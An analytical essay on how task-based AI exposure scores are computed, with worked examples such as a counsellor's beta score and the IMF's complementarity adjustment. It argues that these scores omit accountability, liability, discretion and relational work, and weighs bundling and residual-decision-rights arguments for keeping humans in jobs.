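# What task-based automation measures miss about accountability and care in human roles

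## How exposure to automation is measured from lists of tasks

Task-based measures of automation estimate how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or speed up. An economist takes a standard list of the tasks in an occupation, judges each one, and averages the judgments into a score. *Who Counts as Exposed* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum use such measures to describe which workers AI may affect.

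Critics of these scores mostly object to what the task lists leave out, rather than to the arithmetic. They argue that therapists, nurses and teachers do things that no task list contains: they are accountable for harm, they decide when to make an exception to a rule, and they stay with the same patient or pupil for months. To judge that objection, readers need to know what goes into a score, and the easiest way to learn that is to calculate one by hand.

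### Jobs as lists of tasks

The approach goes back to 2003, when the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers take over tasks rather than whole jobs. In their account, a computer replaces a person in routine work, such as posting entries to a ledger, and makes the person more productive in non-routine analytical and interpersonal work. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later added that technology also creates new tasks for people. This model treats an occupation as a list of tasks, and technology removes some, shortens others and occasionally adds a new one.

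This makes a hard question tractable. Nobody has to decide whether a machine can be a nurse. It is enough to ask whether it can record patients' vital signs, then whether it can draft a discharge note, and so on down the list. The price is a pair of assumptions: that the list holds most of what matters in the job, and that the tasks come apart cleanly enough for separate verdicts to add up to a verdict on the whole. (Economists who study bundles, sets of tasks that one worker holds because splitting them would be costly, have doubts about the clean separation.)

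### The 2023 method, step by step

The most widely cited exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). They are based on a release of O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, that covers 1,016 occupations and describes each of 19,265 tasks in a sentence. For example, one task for acute care nurses is to set up, operate or monitor invasive equipment such as ventilators and catheters.

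For each task, a rater judged whether access to a large language model, or to software built on one, would let a worker of average expertise finish in half the time or less at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if the recipient of the work would not notice, or would not care, that a model had helped. The authors concede that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They wanted one that raters could apply easily, and they set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates.

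The answer put the task under one of these labels:

- E0, no exposure: the model does not halve the time, or it lowers the quality.
- E1, direct exposure: the model on its own, through an interface such as ChatGPT, halves the time.
- E2, exposure through added software: the model on its own does not halve the time, but someone could build software on top of it that would. (Tasks that needed image capabilities had a separate label, E3, which the authors merged into E2 for the analysis.)

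The rubric takes more account of care work than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Raters had to label a task E0 if it requires "a high degree of human interaction", as in-person demonstrations do. The rubric treats responsibility differently. In one worked example, the paper labels an allergist's task of prescribing medication E2 because a model can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription, although it notes that a human must still use judgment to make the final decision.

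An E1 task then counts as 1, an E2 task as one half, and an E0 task as 0. The average over an occupation is the score that the authors call beta:

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

Here E1 and E2 are the shares of the occupation's tasks with each label. The factor of one half discounts E2 tasks because they need software that somebody still has to build and pay for. The paper also reports a lower bound, alpha, which counts only E1 tasks, and an upper bound, zeta, which also counts E2 tasks in full.

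Core tasks usually get twice the weight of supplemental ones in that average. The Department of Labor, in O\*NET's *Task Statements*, classes a task as core if its relevance to the occupation is at least 67% and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0. All other tasks are supplemental. This weighting ignores finer differences in importance. Using O\*NET's importance ratings in one set of analyses changed the results little, though the researchers admit that ignoring importance gives some curious results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

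People and an early version of GPT-4 both did the labelling. The people were the authors, along with annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They worked mainly from O\*NET's "detailed work activities", general descriptions that several occupations can share, and mostly did not know which occupations were involved. This caused problems with activities such as "execute sales or other financial transactions", which a casino cashier does in person but an online merchant can do with only a computer. GPT-4 instead labelled every pairing of task and occupation.

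On beta, the human and GPT-4 labels matched 65.6% of the time, with a correlation of 0.59. On E1 alone, they matched 80.8% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.22. Humans and GPT-4 each gave E1 to about 15% of tasks, so two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. Agreement looks considerably better when the labels are averaged over whole occupations.

### The headline result and the weight behind it

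In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues estimated that around 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and around 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. They used exposure to mean technical potential. They did not distinguish between tools that help workers and tools that replace them, and they did not predict how quickly people would adopt either.

The second figure depends heavily on the one-half weight. By the human ratings, the share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed is 3% if only E1 counts, and as much as 49% if E2 counts in full. Mouchel and colleagues, a team at MIT, call the weight a normative choice that no data can settle. They recomputed the count from GPT-4's labels and found 5.5 million workers in occupations above the halfway mark with a weight of 0, and 74.1 million with a weight of 1. (At the usual weight they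 get 36.2 million, or 27.7% of workers. That figure rests on GPT-4's labels and should not be read as an update of the 19%.)

Exposure scores also depend on the rater. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores*, gave three frontier models the same rubric and tasks, and the highest mean exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. A single occupation's score therefore needs a wide margin of error, even before considering accountability or care.

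### A counsellor's score, worked by hand

The table below uses six of the 27 rated tasks in O\*NET's *Mental Health Counselors* to show the arithmetic. Its labels are illustrative, not the published ones, and apply the 2023 rubric as a reasonable rater might. All 27 tasks are core on the current list, but an older version from O\*NET release 28, also titled *Mental Health Counselors*, lists supervising other staff as supplemental. The table follows the older version on that point to show the effect of giving core tasks double weight.

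| Task (shortened) | Label | Reason | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare and maintain treatment records and reports | E1 | Mostly writing and reworking text | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gather information about community resources | E2 | Needs web search, which the 2023 rubric assumed the model lacked | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Develop and implement treatment plans | E2 | Like the allergist's prescription: the model drafts, a person decides | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
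| Encourage clients to express their feelings | E0 | High degree of human interaction | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Perform crisis interventions with clients | E0 | High degree of human interaction | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Supervise other counsellors and staff | E0 | High degree of human interaction | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 11 | 4 |

Beta is 4 ÷ 11, or about 0.36. If supervision were a core task, beta would be 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33. Alpha, which ignores the E2 tasks, is 0.18. Zeta, which counts them in full, is 0.55, just over half.

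The score also changes as technology improves. The 2023 rubric describes a model that takes in about 2,000 words and has no access to recent facts. Mouchel and colleagues rewrote it in 2026 for a system that browses the web and works in ordinary office software. Under their version, the search for community resources plausibly becomes E1, and beta rises to 5 ÷ 11, or 0.45.

### What else the counsellor does

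Suppose the same counsellor also holds a state licence, which she could lose over a badly handled case. She may have to break confidentiality, for instance to protect someone a client has threatened. She also sees the same clients from week to week.

The score stays at 0.36 because beta depends only on the labels and the weights, and the labels concern time saved at equal quality. Two counsellors with identical task lists get the same score even if one answers to a licensing board and the other answers to nobody. The score is also the same whether one counsellor sees a client for two years or forty strangers each see that client once.

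The task with the highest importance rating, 99 out of 100, is keeping clients' treatment records confidential. Further down the list are assessing the risk of suicide, intervening in a crisis to keep patients and others safe, and exchanging necessary information with families and police. The list doesn't include deciding to set confidentiality aside for the sake of these other duties.

The Department of Labor does collect data on some of this, just not in the task list. On the same O\*NET page, 68% of respondents report a lot of freedom to make decisions without supervision. Some 54% say that a mistake they could not easily correct would have extremely or very serious results. Building working relationships and "maintaining them over time" has an importance of 91 out of 100, and state licences appear under credentials. The 2023 method draws only on tasks and the detailed work activities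 linked to them, so none of these entries reaches the score. (An obvious repair is to feed them in, which some adjusted measures of exposure do.)

The quality test arguably captures some of this already, because if clients would mind that a model had helped, then quality is not equal and the task belongs under E0. The instruction about human interaction also keeps much face-to-face counselling out of the exposed share. But that instruction concerns only contact, which a competent stranger could also provide. The quality test required raters to guess what clients would mind, one task at a time, in jobs that most of the raters had never done.

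### Accountability, liability, discretion and relational work

The licence, the broken confidence and the weekly sessions are different sorts of omission, and it is worth having separate words for them.

Someone is accountable when they must explain their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. For example, a counsellor is accountable when she has to justify her risk assessment to a licensing board after a client has died by suicide.

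Liability is the legal form of accountability, an enforceable duty to pay or be penalised for harm. The counsellor is liable if a court orders her to pay damages to the client's family. Liability and accountability in the wider sense do not always fall on the same person. A board can reprimand a counsellor who owes no damages, and an employer can pay damages for a mistake that the person who made it never has to explain.

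Discretion is recognised authority to decide a case on its particulars, even when that means departing from the usual rule. A counsellor uses it when she warns the person her client has threatened. A clerk who leaks the client's file with the same good intentions breaks a rule without exercising discretion, because the clerk has no recognised authority to make that decision.

Relational work is work whose value depends partly on a continuing relationship between the worker and the person served. Suppose the first eight sessions with a worker lead a client to mention in the ninth something he had held back. Part of the ninth session's value then comes from his relationship with that worker.

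### The warnings in the original paper

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far occupations break down into tasks, and whether the approach "systematically omits certain categories of skills or tasks" that competent work tacitly requires. If the breakdown does not validly represent how people do most of the work in an occupation, they add, their exposure analysis "would largely be invalidated". They also note that their annotators came from a narrow range of occupations, and that good labels would need people who do the jobs or know them in depth.

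They also note, in a passage less often quoted, that human raters and GPT-4 had difficulty labelling tasks for which some regulation or norm requires or suggests human oversight, judgment or empathy, such as making decisions and counselling. They did not examine these disagreements rigorously, so the cause is unknown. Plausibly, some raters considered whether a model could do the task, while others considered whether anyone would let it. Several tasks in the counsellor's table are of the kind that raters found hard to label.

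Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, a review from the AI company Cohere's research group, trace the use of the 2023 scores in later policy studies and find that these studies do not always repeat the scores' stated limits. Some researchers do repeat them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (November 2026), a study of working conditions, uses the GPT-4-rated beta as its main measure of exposure to language models but notes that beta is not a record of workers completing tasks with AI.

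Lund and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can score judgment, trust and relationships outside a specific workplace. They base this on the replication by Yin and colleagues, in which the three models' ratings differed most for supervisory roles and for occupations that combine cognitive and physical tasks. Lund and colleagues link this pattern to tacit knowledge and relational work. That link seems premature for the mixed occupations, where the ratings may differ because it is unclear which part of a task takes up the time. The differences for supervisors are more suggestive, since much of a supervisor's job is making decisions and answering for what other people do.

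## The view that task measures work once responsibility is added

A defender of exposure scores can accept every point about the counsellor's licence and her long-standing clients and still leave her score unchanged. On this view, economists only ever meant exposure to measure what AI can do. An estimate of how much of a job AI could speed up can be accurate without covering who gets sued, just as a measure of a drug's potency can be accurate without covering who may prescribe it.

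The defender would also prefer, with good reason, to measure responsibility separately from what language models can do, and then combine the two measures openly. Language models improve every few months, while licensing law takes years to change. If a single number mixed them, nobody could tell which had caused it to change. Much of the data for measuring responsibility already exists in the O\*NET entries that the 2023 method left out.

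### The IMF's adjusted index

The best-known attempt is by Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), economists at the International Monetary Fund. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* starts from an exposure index by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans that uses abilities rather than tasks. The index links ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, to 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension, and weights each ability by how common and how important it is in an occupation.

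Such an index, by design, does not distinguish between AI replacing workers and AI helping them. Pizzinelli and colleagues therefore add a second number, θ (theta), which they call potential complementarity. A high θ means AI is more likely to support people in the job than to replace them.

To calculate θ, they took 11 of the 57 "work contexts" in O\*NET, which describe the physical and social conditions of a job on a scale from 0 to 100. They sorted these into five groups and added a sixth component for training:

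- Communication: face-to-face discussions and public speaking.
- Responsibility: responsibility for outcomes, and responsibility for others' health and safety.
- Physical conditions: exposure to the outdoors and physical proximity to others.
- Criticality: consequence of errors, freedom of decisions and frequency of decisions.
- Routine: degree of automation (reversed, so that less automated jobs score higher) and how unstructured the work is.
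- Skills: O\*NET's "job zone", which runs from 1 to 5 according to the education, training and experience a job needs. They multiply it by 20.

The reasoning differs by group. Societies will presumably hesitate to let AI fully take over work where errors are grave, such as flying an aeroplane or diagnosing a disease. Job zones are included because occupations with long training have more room to teach people to work with AI.

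Averaging within each group, then across the six components, and dividing by 100 gives θ. The adjustment is then:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − θ<sub>min</sub>))

Here θ<sub>min</sub> is 0.31, the lowest value in any occupation. This is the value for hand cutters and trimmers, who keep their full exposure score. Oral and maxillofacial surgeons have the highest value, 0.78, so the largest possible discount is 47%.

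### A judge and a clerk

Pizzinelli and colleagues cite judges as an example of a highly exposed job in which AI could become a supporting tool. Clerical jobs, by contrast, have the highest adjusted exposure of any broad group. The component scores below are illustrative, and both jobs start from an assumed exposure of 0.80.

| Component | Judge | Clerk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communication | 80 | 45 |
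| Responsibility | 50 | 30 |
| Physical conditions | 25 | 25 |
| Criticality | 85 | 50 |
| Routine (higher means less routine) | 80 | 50 |
| Skills | 100 (job zone 5) | 40 (job zone 2) |
| θ (average ÷ 100) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Discount (θ − 0.31) | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Adjusted exposure | 0.80 × 0.61 = 0.49 | 0.80 × 0.91 = 0.73 |

The formula separates two jobs that had the same raw score, in the direction most people would expect. But the responsibility group contributes only 0.03 of the 0.30 gap in θ, while training contributes 0.10.

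Other plausible scores would divide the gap differently, but the weights are fixed. Each component makes up a sixth of θ, and consequence of errors is one of three items in its group. Moving a job from the bottom of that scale to the top, with everything else equal, raises θ by 0.056 and lowers the job's exposure by less than 6%. That reduction seems far too small for the difference between a job where mistakes are trivial and one where they kill people.

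The responsibility group also measures something narrower than its name suggests. O\*NET rates "responsibility for outcomes" by how responsible the worker is for the results of *other workers*, which is a measure of supervision. A judge who sits alone could therefore score low. None of the 11 contexts covers whether anybody can question, discipline or sue the person doing the job.

### How much weight responsibility should get

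Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the contexts on their own judgement. They tested the choice, for example by dropping one component at a time. They also checked for redundancy and found that the two strongest underlying patterns explain only about 65% of the variation in the six components, so the components measure different things. It is harder to judge whether they are the right things to measure, which would take data on where AI has replaced people.

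Their other main caveat is that the adjustment may lose force. As AI becomes more precise and people trust it more, it may replace workers even in jobs with a lot of responsibility. They allow for this with a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − *w* × (θ − θ<sub>min</sub>))

At *w* = 1 the judge scores 0.49 and the clerk 0.73, as before. At *w* = 0.5 the scores are 0.64 and 0.76. At *w* = 0 both return to 0.80, and the judge's responsibilities make no difference.

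The choice of *w* affects the paper's main results too. The full adjustment almost closes the gap in exposure between the two rich countries studied (the US and the UK) and most of the emerging economies, but substantial gaps remain when *w* is 0.5. Pizzinelli and colleagues use 0.5 as an illustration and don't estimate the true value, which they say depends on social norms and technical obstacles that could change in either direction.

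This is awkward for the defence, because much of what the critics care about is in *w*. The O\*NET data can show that judges make weighty decisions, but not whether society will keep insisting that a person make them. The formula relies on an assumption about that. It also applies one *w* to every occupation, although people could easily come to trust AI with tax assessments long before criminal sentences.

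### Capping automation where failure is costly

*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026), by two researchers at aSSIST University in Seoul, gives responsibility much more weight. They used four open-weight language models to score 2,087 of O\*NET's detailed work activities separately for feasibility and risk.

Feasibility runs from 0 to 3. At 3, a language model can do the activity without other tools. At 2 it needs plug-ins such as web search, at 1 engineers must connect it to other systems, and at 0 the activity needs a human. Risk runs from 1 to 5. A typo is a 1, losing a single client is a 3, legal action is a 4, and danger to human life is a 5. Gao and Huang then convert each pair of scores into an automation index:

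| Feasibility | Risk 1–2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 (litigation) | Risk 5 (injury or death) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the index never exceeds 0.3 where failure risks a lawsuit, and it is 0 where failure could injure someone, no matter how capable the model is. Gao and Huang present the index as the chance that an activity loses all human involvement within one to three years, but they tell readers to treat it as a relative ranking, not a forecast. The values in the table are rules of thumb, which they hope someone will recalibrate with data on insurance settlements.

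Each task takes the lowest index among its activities. If a task has four activities that AI could fully automate and one that could kill someone, the task gets 0, whereas an average would give 0.8. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' indices, weighted by importance. Data scientists score 0.71, near the top, and home health aides score 0.02, near the bottom. Only 41 of the 923 occupations reach 0.6.

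These results largely follow from the rules. Gao and Huang acknowledge this for the bottom of the ranking, where they wrote the veto on dangerous work into the formula. They also recalculated the rankings under looser and stricter rules, and the order barely changed (rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with the original). They reasonably read this as a sign of robustness. But the stricter rules set all legally risky activities to 0, and if that hardly changes the order of occupations, litigation risk can't have much effect on it. Feasibility and the veto on physical danger probably determine most of the order.

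### Whose estimate of the risk counts

Gao and Huang also compared the models' scores with those of 31 experts on 100 activities. Eleven of the experts worked in technology. The other 20 came from law, ethics, human resources and corporate management. On the 34 activities where the models disagreed most with one another, the managers and lawyers gave an average risk of 2.86, against 2.51 from the models. (The technologists fell in between, at 2.69.)

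The paper calls this gap an "institutional premium". People who would have to answer for a failure give it a higher severity rating than a model does, since nobody can sue or bankrupt a model. In interviews, managers described the step from level 3 to level 4, where lawsuits begin, as a difference in kind.

That is plausible, but the managers and lawyers may simply have spread their ratings less than the models did. On the 49 activities where the models all agreed, the same managers and lawyers gave lower risk scores than the models, 3.65 against 3.80. Their averages were closer to the middle of the scale in both cases, which a narrower spread could explain.

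Gao and Huang left the gap out of their final scores. They argue that the cap and the veto already account for institutional caution, so raising the risk scores as well would count it twice. I think this is reasonable as modelling, but it has the odd result that where lawyers and language models disagreed about what is risky, the published index uses the language models' risk scores.

### Liability scored one activity at a time

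The larger problem is that Gao and Huang score individual activities "stripped of their broader occupational context", while liability rarely attaches to units of work that small.

Suppose a new client tells a clinic's AI intake system that he has stopped taking his medication. The system records this correctly. Another program writes an accurate summary that mentions it in the fourth paragraph. A scheduling program offers him the next free appointment, in five weeks. On the paper's scales, recording and summarising might each score 3 for feasibility and 2 for risk. Scheduling might score 2 for both, since it looks harmless out of context because hairdressers do it too. These scores give indexes of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7.

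If the client then comes to harm, it is because nobody was looking after the case, which isn't on the list of activities. No single activity went wrong, and the lowest-score rule doesn't help because the lowest score is 0.7. Scoring liability this way therefore repeats the original omission, at least for harms that arise between activities.

The rule does better with harms that arise inside one activity, since a single dangerous step holds back the whole task. But Gao and Huang go back to averaging when they move from tasks to occupations. A job with 20 equally important tasks, 19 of them fully automatable and one vetoed, would score 0.95. If one fatal step keeps a human in the task, it is strange that one fatal task does so little to keep a human in the job. (How much it should do depends on what it costs to split the job up.)

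The two scales also overlap. The instructions to the models reserve a feasibility score of 0 for activities that involve, among other things, "critical moral and legal final decisions". A zero can therefore mean either that AI cannot do the activity or that a person ought to answer for it. The defence was meant to keep these two meanings separate.

Another option is to treat responsibility as a cost. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) model a firm that assigns each task by comparing the costs of using a person and an AI system, including the risks of unreliability, non-compliance and reputational damage. In the simplest version, the cheaper one gets the whole task unless a rule requires a minimum human share. This suits liability, because damages and fines are costs, but it suits accountability less well, since a duty to explain oneself to a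 patient's family has no obvious price. They say they give no complete account of how organisations divide decision rights and accountability between humans and AI.

### Asking the people who do the work

Another way to fill the gap is to ask workers. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations and had 52 AI experts assess the technology, covering 844 tasks. They introduced a Human Agency Scale, from H1 to H5, to rate how much human involvement a task needs to be done well. Workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks, even after thinking about job losses and how much they enjoyed the work.

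Lund and colleagues review several families of newer measures and point to what the audit calls the "Red Light" zone, the tasks that AI could do but that workers don't want automated. They argue that a score that leaves out what workers want will overpredict displacement wherever workers have a say in how they work.

The audit fixes a weakness of the 2023 scores, whose annotators mostly hadn't done the jobs they rated. But it is a limited measure of accountability. A counsellor may be delighted to have AI write her treatment notes, even though those notes may be the main evidence if a client's family later sues her. The audit also collects the views of workers and AI experts, but the people harmed by a mistake are often clients, patients and pupils.

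### Adjusting a score that moves

Adjusting a score for responsibility also requires the score to be fairly stable. In their replication, Yin and colleagues found a 3.6-fold spread in mean exposure, and agreement between models on identical tasks as low as 57%. The choice of model changed the estimated county-level effect of exposure on employment from significantly negative to positive but insignificant.

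Summaries of this study describe its best-known range, 14% to 51%, differently. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes it as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. Yin's own opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), describes it as the share of occupations with high exposure. The first description fits the paper's own figure for mean exposure, since 51% is about 3.6 times 14%.

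A difference of that size would far exceed the IMF's adjustment, which can cut a score by at most 47%. Worse, the supervisory jobs on which the models disagree most should also score highest on O\*NET's question about other workers' results. The IMF would therefore be making large corrections to unreliable scores for these jobs.

The Felten index, which the IMF uses, avoids this problem because it relies on crowd-sourced ratings of how AI applications relate to abilities. But Eloundou and colleagues found that the Felten index was mostly uncorrelated with their scores once they controlled for other measures, so applying the same θ to both could produce quite different lists of vulnerable jobs.

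Newer evidence supports the defence. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different rubric with three newer models and found that their occupation scores correlated at about 0.97. So using models as raters doesn't inevitably cause the instability, although models can agree and still share a mistake. Small choices can still change the ratings. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), the mean rating rose from 1.33 to 1.64 when the standing instructions told the model it was a coding agent with tools.

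Researchers are working on the problem of unstable ratings. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) combines nine models and carries their disagreement through to the final estimates. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) has models look up evidence before they score, which lowers the scores of some occupations, including data entry keyers and software testers. Yin wants researchers to keep using exposure scores but publish ranges. The defence looks sound on this point, because unstable ratings are a technical problem that technical work seems to be reducing.

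### Responsibility before and after deployment

An added variable can capture roughly how much responsibility a job carries compared with other jobs. This helps people planning retraining programmes, because lawyers and telemarketers have similar raw exposure in the IMF data but different prospects.

Responsibility might also help explain who uses AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used a national survey of US workers and found that exposure scores explain some of the variation in use across occupations and tasks, but far from all of it. Responsibility could account for part of the rest, and researchers could test that. It could not account for all the remaining variation, because they also found large differences in use between workers who do very similar work, and an occupation's score is the same for everyone in it.

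The variable can't show whether anyone still bears the responsibility once AI is doing the work. O\*NET's ratings describe a job as people do it now, so if a hospital gives its overnight triage to an AI system, the rating for nurses' responsibility for others' health doesn't change. Whether somebody must explain a missed case of sepsis the next morning depends on the hospital's contract with the developer, on licensing rules, and on whether the hospital has put a particular person in charge. θ would be the same for two hospitals that bought the same system but settled these matters differently.

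Gao and Huang's risk scale has a related problem because its highest level includes the loss of a licence. If that means a professional's licence, the risk exists only while a licensed professional does the work. Replacing the professional with software would then remove that risk without making patients any safer.

A defender of task measures could reply that this can also be measured. For each AI system in use, someone could record who answers for its errors, whether that person has the power to stop it, and who pays for harm. These records would be valuable, but they would describe individual deployments instead of occupations, and nobody could compile them from a list of tasks.

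## The view that authority and liability hold jobs together

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) ask why employers give so many different tasks to one person. They argue that labour markets price jobs rather than tasks. For example, if a clinic hires a counsellor both to see clients and to write the notes, an AI system that writes good notes threatens her job only if the clinic can cheaply separate the note-writing from her other work.

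On this view, exposure scores leave out the cost of splitting up a job. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, attributes part of that cost to liability. He adds that organisations need people who have the authority to decide matters that no rule covers and who take the blame afterwards.

### A model with two tasks

The model describes a job with two tasks. AI can either assist the worker with one task while she keeps both, or do that task by itself and leave her the other. Garicano and colleagues call the job a weak bundle if separating the tasks costs little and a strong bundle if it costs a lot.

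Whether a firm splits a job between a worker and AI depends on how long the worker needs to understand what the AI did, as an invented example shows. Suppose an accountant spends six hours preparing a client's figures and four hours advising the client. If an AI assistant helps her prepare the figures in half the time, the whole job takes her seven hours. If AI prepares the figures alone, she needs four hours for the advice, plus time to understand the figures. If understanding them takes one hour, splitting the job uses five hours of her time, and the firm will split it. If it takes five hours because the client's affairs are a mess, splitting uses nine hours, and the firm will keep the job whole. The break-even point is three hours, ignoring the price of the AI.

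Jobs can become narrower without becoming fewer. If accountants spend five hours per client instead of ten, their total work falls only if the number of clients less than doubles. This is why Garicano and colleagues find that AI displaces people from weak bundles only once demand is sufficiently inelastic, meaning that lower prices no longer attract many more customers. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* concludes that even weakly bundled workers should have plenty to do until then.

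In a strong bundle, AI improves the worker's performance without replacing her, and she keeps a larger share of what the customer pays. But the accountant who kept her whole job went from spending ten hours on each client to seven. A strong bundle ensures that a human does the job, but not that the work needs as many humans as before.

Bundles can also weaken. In a July 2026 talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano called unbundling, rather than automation, the real threat to workers. If coordination becomes easier, AI takes over more tasks and leaves reduced jobs that many more people could do, which pushes down pay. AI may itself make coordination easier. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes that AI can change how hard it is to pass context from one task to another, and so regroup tasks into different jobs even when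 it fully automates none of them.

### What makes a job costly to split

In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, an essay in his newsletter, Garicano names three conditions that strengthen a bundle.

Unpredictable demand is one thing that holds jobs together. A company often learns that a customer call is difficult only halfway through, so it can't reliably send the difficult calls to people and the rest to AI. Yanhui Wu spent time at a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised model for two years. The firm still relied on people to recognise what customers left unsaid and to avoid the sort of exchange that ends up on social media. A senior manager there said that constantly switching between AI and human agents would cost too much.

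How much protection this gives depends on how often calls turn difficult. Suppose a person takes ten minutes over any call. AI handles the routine calls alone and passes on the difficult ones, which take the person ten minutes each, plus time to catch up. If half the calls are difficult, using AI saves human time as long as catching up takes less than ten minutes per call. If only one in five is difficult, that limit rises to 40 minutes. So the protection weakens as AI gets better at difficult calls, even if handovers don't improve.

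Another condition is that doing one task makes the worker better at the other. Garicano's example is a radiologist who reads a scan better after speaking with the patient and reviewing the record. Similarly, a counsellor might notice a pattern while writing up her sessions, in which case no longer writing the notes would make her worse at the sessions.

The remaining condition is joint output whose faults nobody can trace. Garicano takes this from the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who pointed out that when people produce something together, their contributions are hard to separate. If AI drafts a document and a human signs it, it may be unclear who made any error in it. Banks, regulators and clients want someone to blame, so they want a person responsible for the whole.

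I think this last condition supports a narrower conclusion than the other two. It is a reason to put one person in charge of the result, but not for that person to do the tasks. Alchian and Demsetz's solution was a monitor who oversees a team, and one monitor can oversee many AI systems.

Economists can't yet say which jobs meet these conditions. Garicano said in the talk that there is a lack of good research on which bundles will survive.

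### Accountants, clerks and travel agents

Garicano's main example is accounting. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts 1.6 million of them, with median pay of $81,680, and projects 5% growth through 2034. For bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, it projects a 6% fall over the same decade. Garicano argues that a firm can easily split off tasks like recording transactions and reconciling ledgers, while the accountant interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit that a bank will rely on, and carries the legal exposure.

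The figures are consistent with this explanation, but they are not a test of it. The growth rates are projections, accountants have more training than clerks, and many of the 1.6 million never sign an audit.

Automation has also affected some clerks differently from others. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Computers took over similar routine work from both, but wages rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks. The reason seems to be that the remaining tasks required more expertise from accounting clerks and less from inventory clerks. A job can therefore lose tasks and pay better, but it may also employ fewer people because fewer qualify for it.

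This appears to have happened to travel agents. Their employment is more than 60% below its dot-com peak, according to figures from Ernie Tedeschi of Stripe Economics that Garicano cites. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Online booking took over searching and ticketing, and many of the agents who stayed moved upmarket, charging planning fees and arranging luxury trips. Garicano attributes the remaining agents' higher earnings to this split, in which software took the easily separated work and people kept the rest.

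A reader commenting on Silicon Continent objected that the agents who remained are a selected group. If the worst-paid agents left, average pay would rise even if nobody got a raise. Selection alone could produce the whole increase. Suppose that of 100 agents in 2000, 60 earned 79% of the private-sector average and 40 earned 99%, for an average of 87%. If the 60 leave and the other 40 still earn 99%, the average becomes 99%.

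The real distribution was surely different, and some survivors probably did gain. Finding out would require following the same agents over time. The reader also suggested that the survivors may earn less than they would have without online booking, and a comparison of averages can't rule that out either.

### Decisions that no contract foresaw

Garicano thinks that bundling alone understates the case for human work, because organisations also have to settle conflicts. A building contract may set a March deadline but not specify who gets access to a wall when the electrician and the plumber both need it on the same day, so a manager decides. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore called this authority residual decision rights, meaning the right to decide whatever contracts and procedures leave open.

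A counsellor has some of these rights too. No protocol covers every hint a client drops in the last five minutes of a session, so the counsellor has to decide whether to let the next client wait.

According to Garicano, a person who holds such rights must meet three requirements. They need knowledge that colleagues share only with people they trust, because sharing it gives away bargaining power. They must be someone who can be sued, dismissed or publicly blamed. And they must make the decision legitimate, since people accept outcomes they dislike if the process seems fair and the person who decided is accountable.

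AI falls short mainly on consequences. Nobody can sue an AI agent, and replacing one does not signal a fresh start as dismissing a chief executive does. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire this standing, but the institutions that give it to people, such as professional licensing and courts that can compel testimony, took centuries to build. Until AI has equivalents, he argues, some human will have to hold the residual decision rights. (A company that deploys AI can already be sued over what the AI does, which may make the wait less important.)

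The argument is persuasive that some human must answer for the work, but it doesn't establish how many. Garicano mentions that when a product launch at the audio company Sonos failed, the chief executive lost the job and the company moved on. In that example, one person answered for the work of a whole company.

### One signature, ten times as many cases

Statutory audit shows the problem because the law determines who must sign. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) lists audit sign-off under "regulatory necessity", along with the rule that a driver must keep effective control of a vehicle. AI may do parts of the work, but the law still requires a responsible human. The paper also describes chartered accountants who now largely validate results and sign filings, because AI tools do their routine bookkeeping. In both cases a human still signs,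 but much of the work that used to come with signing could go to AI or already has.

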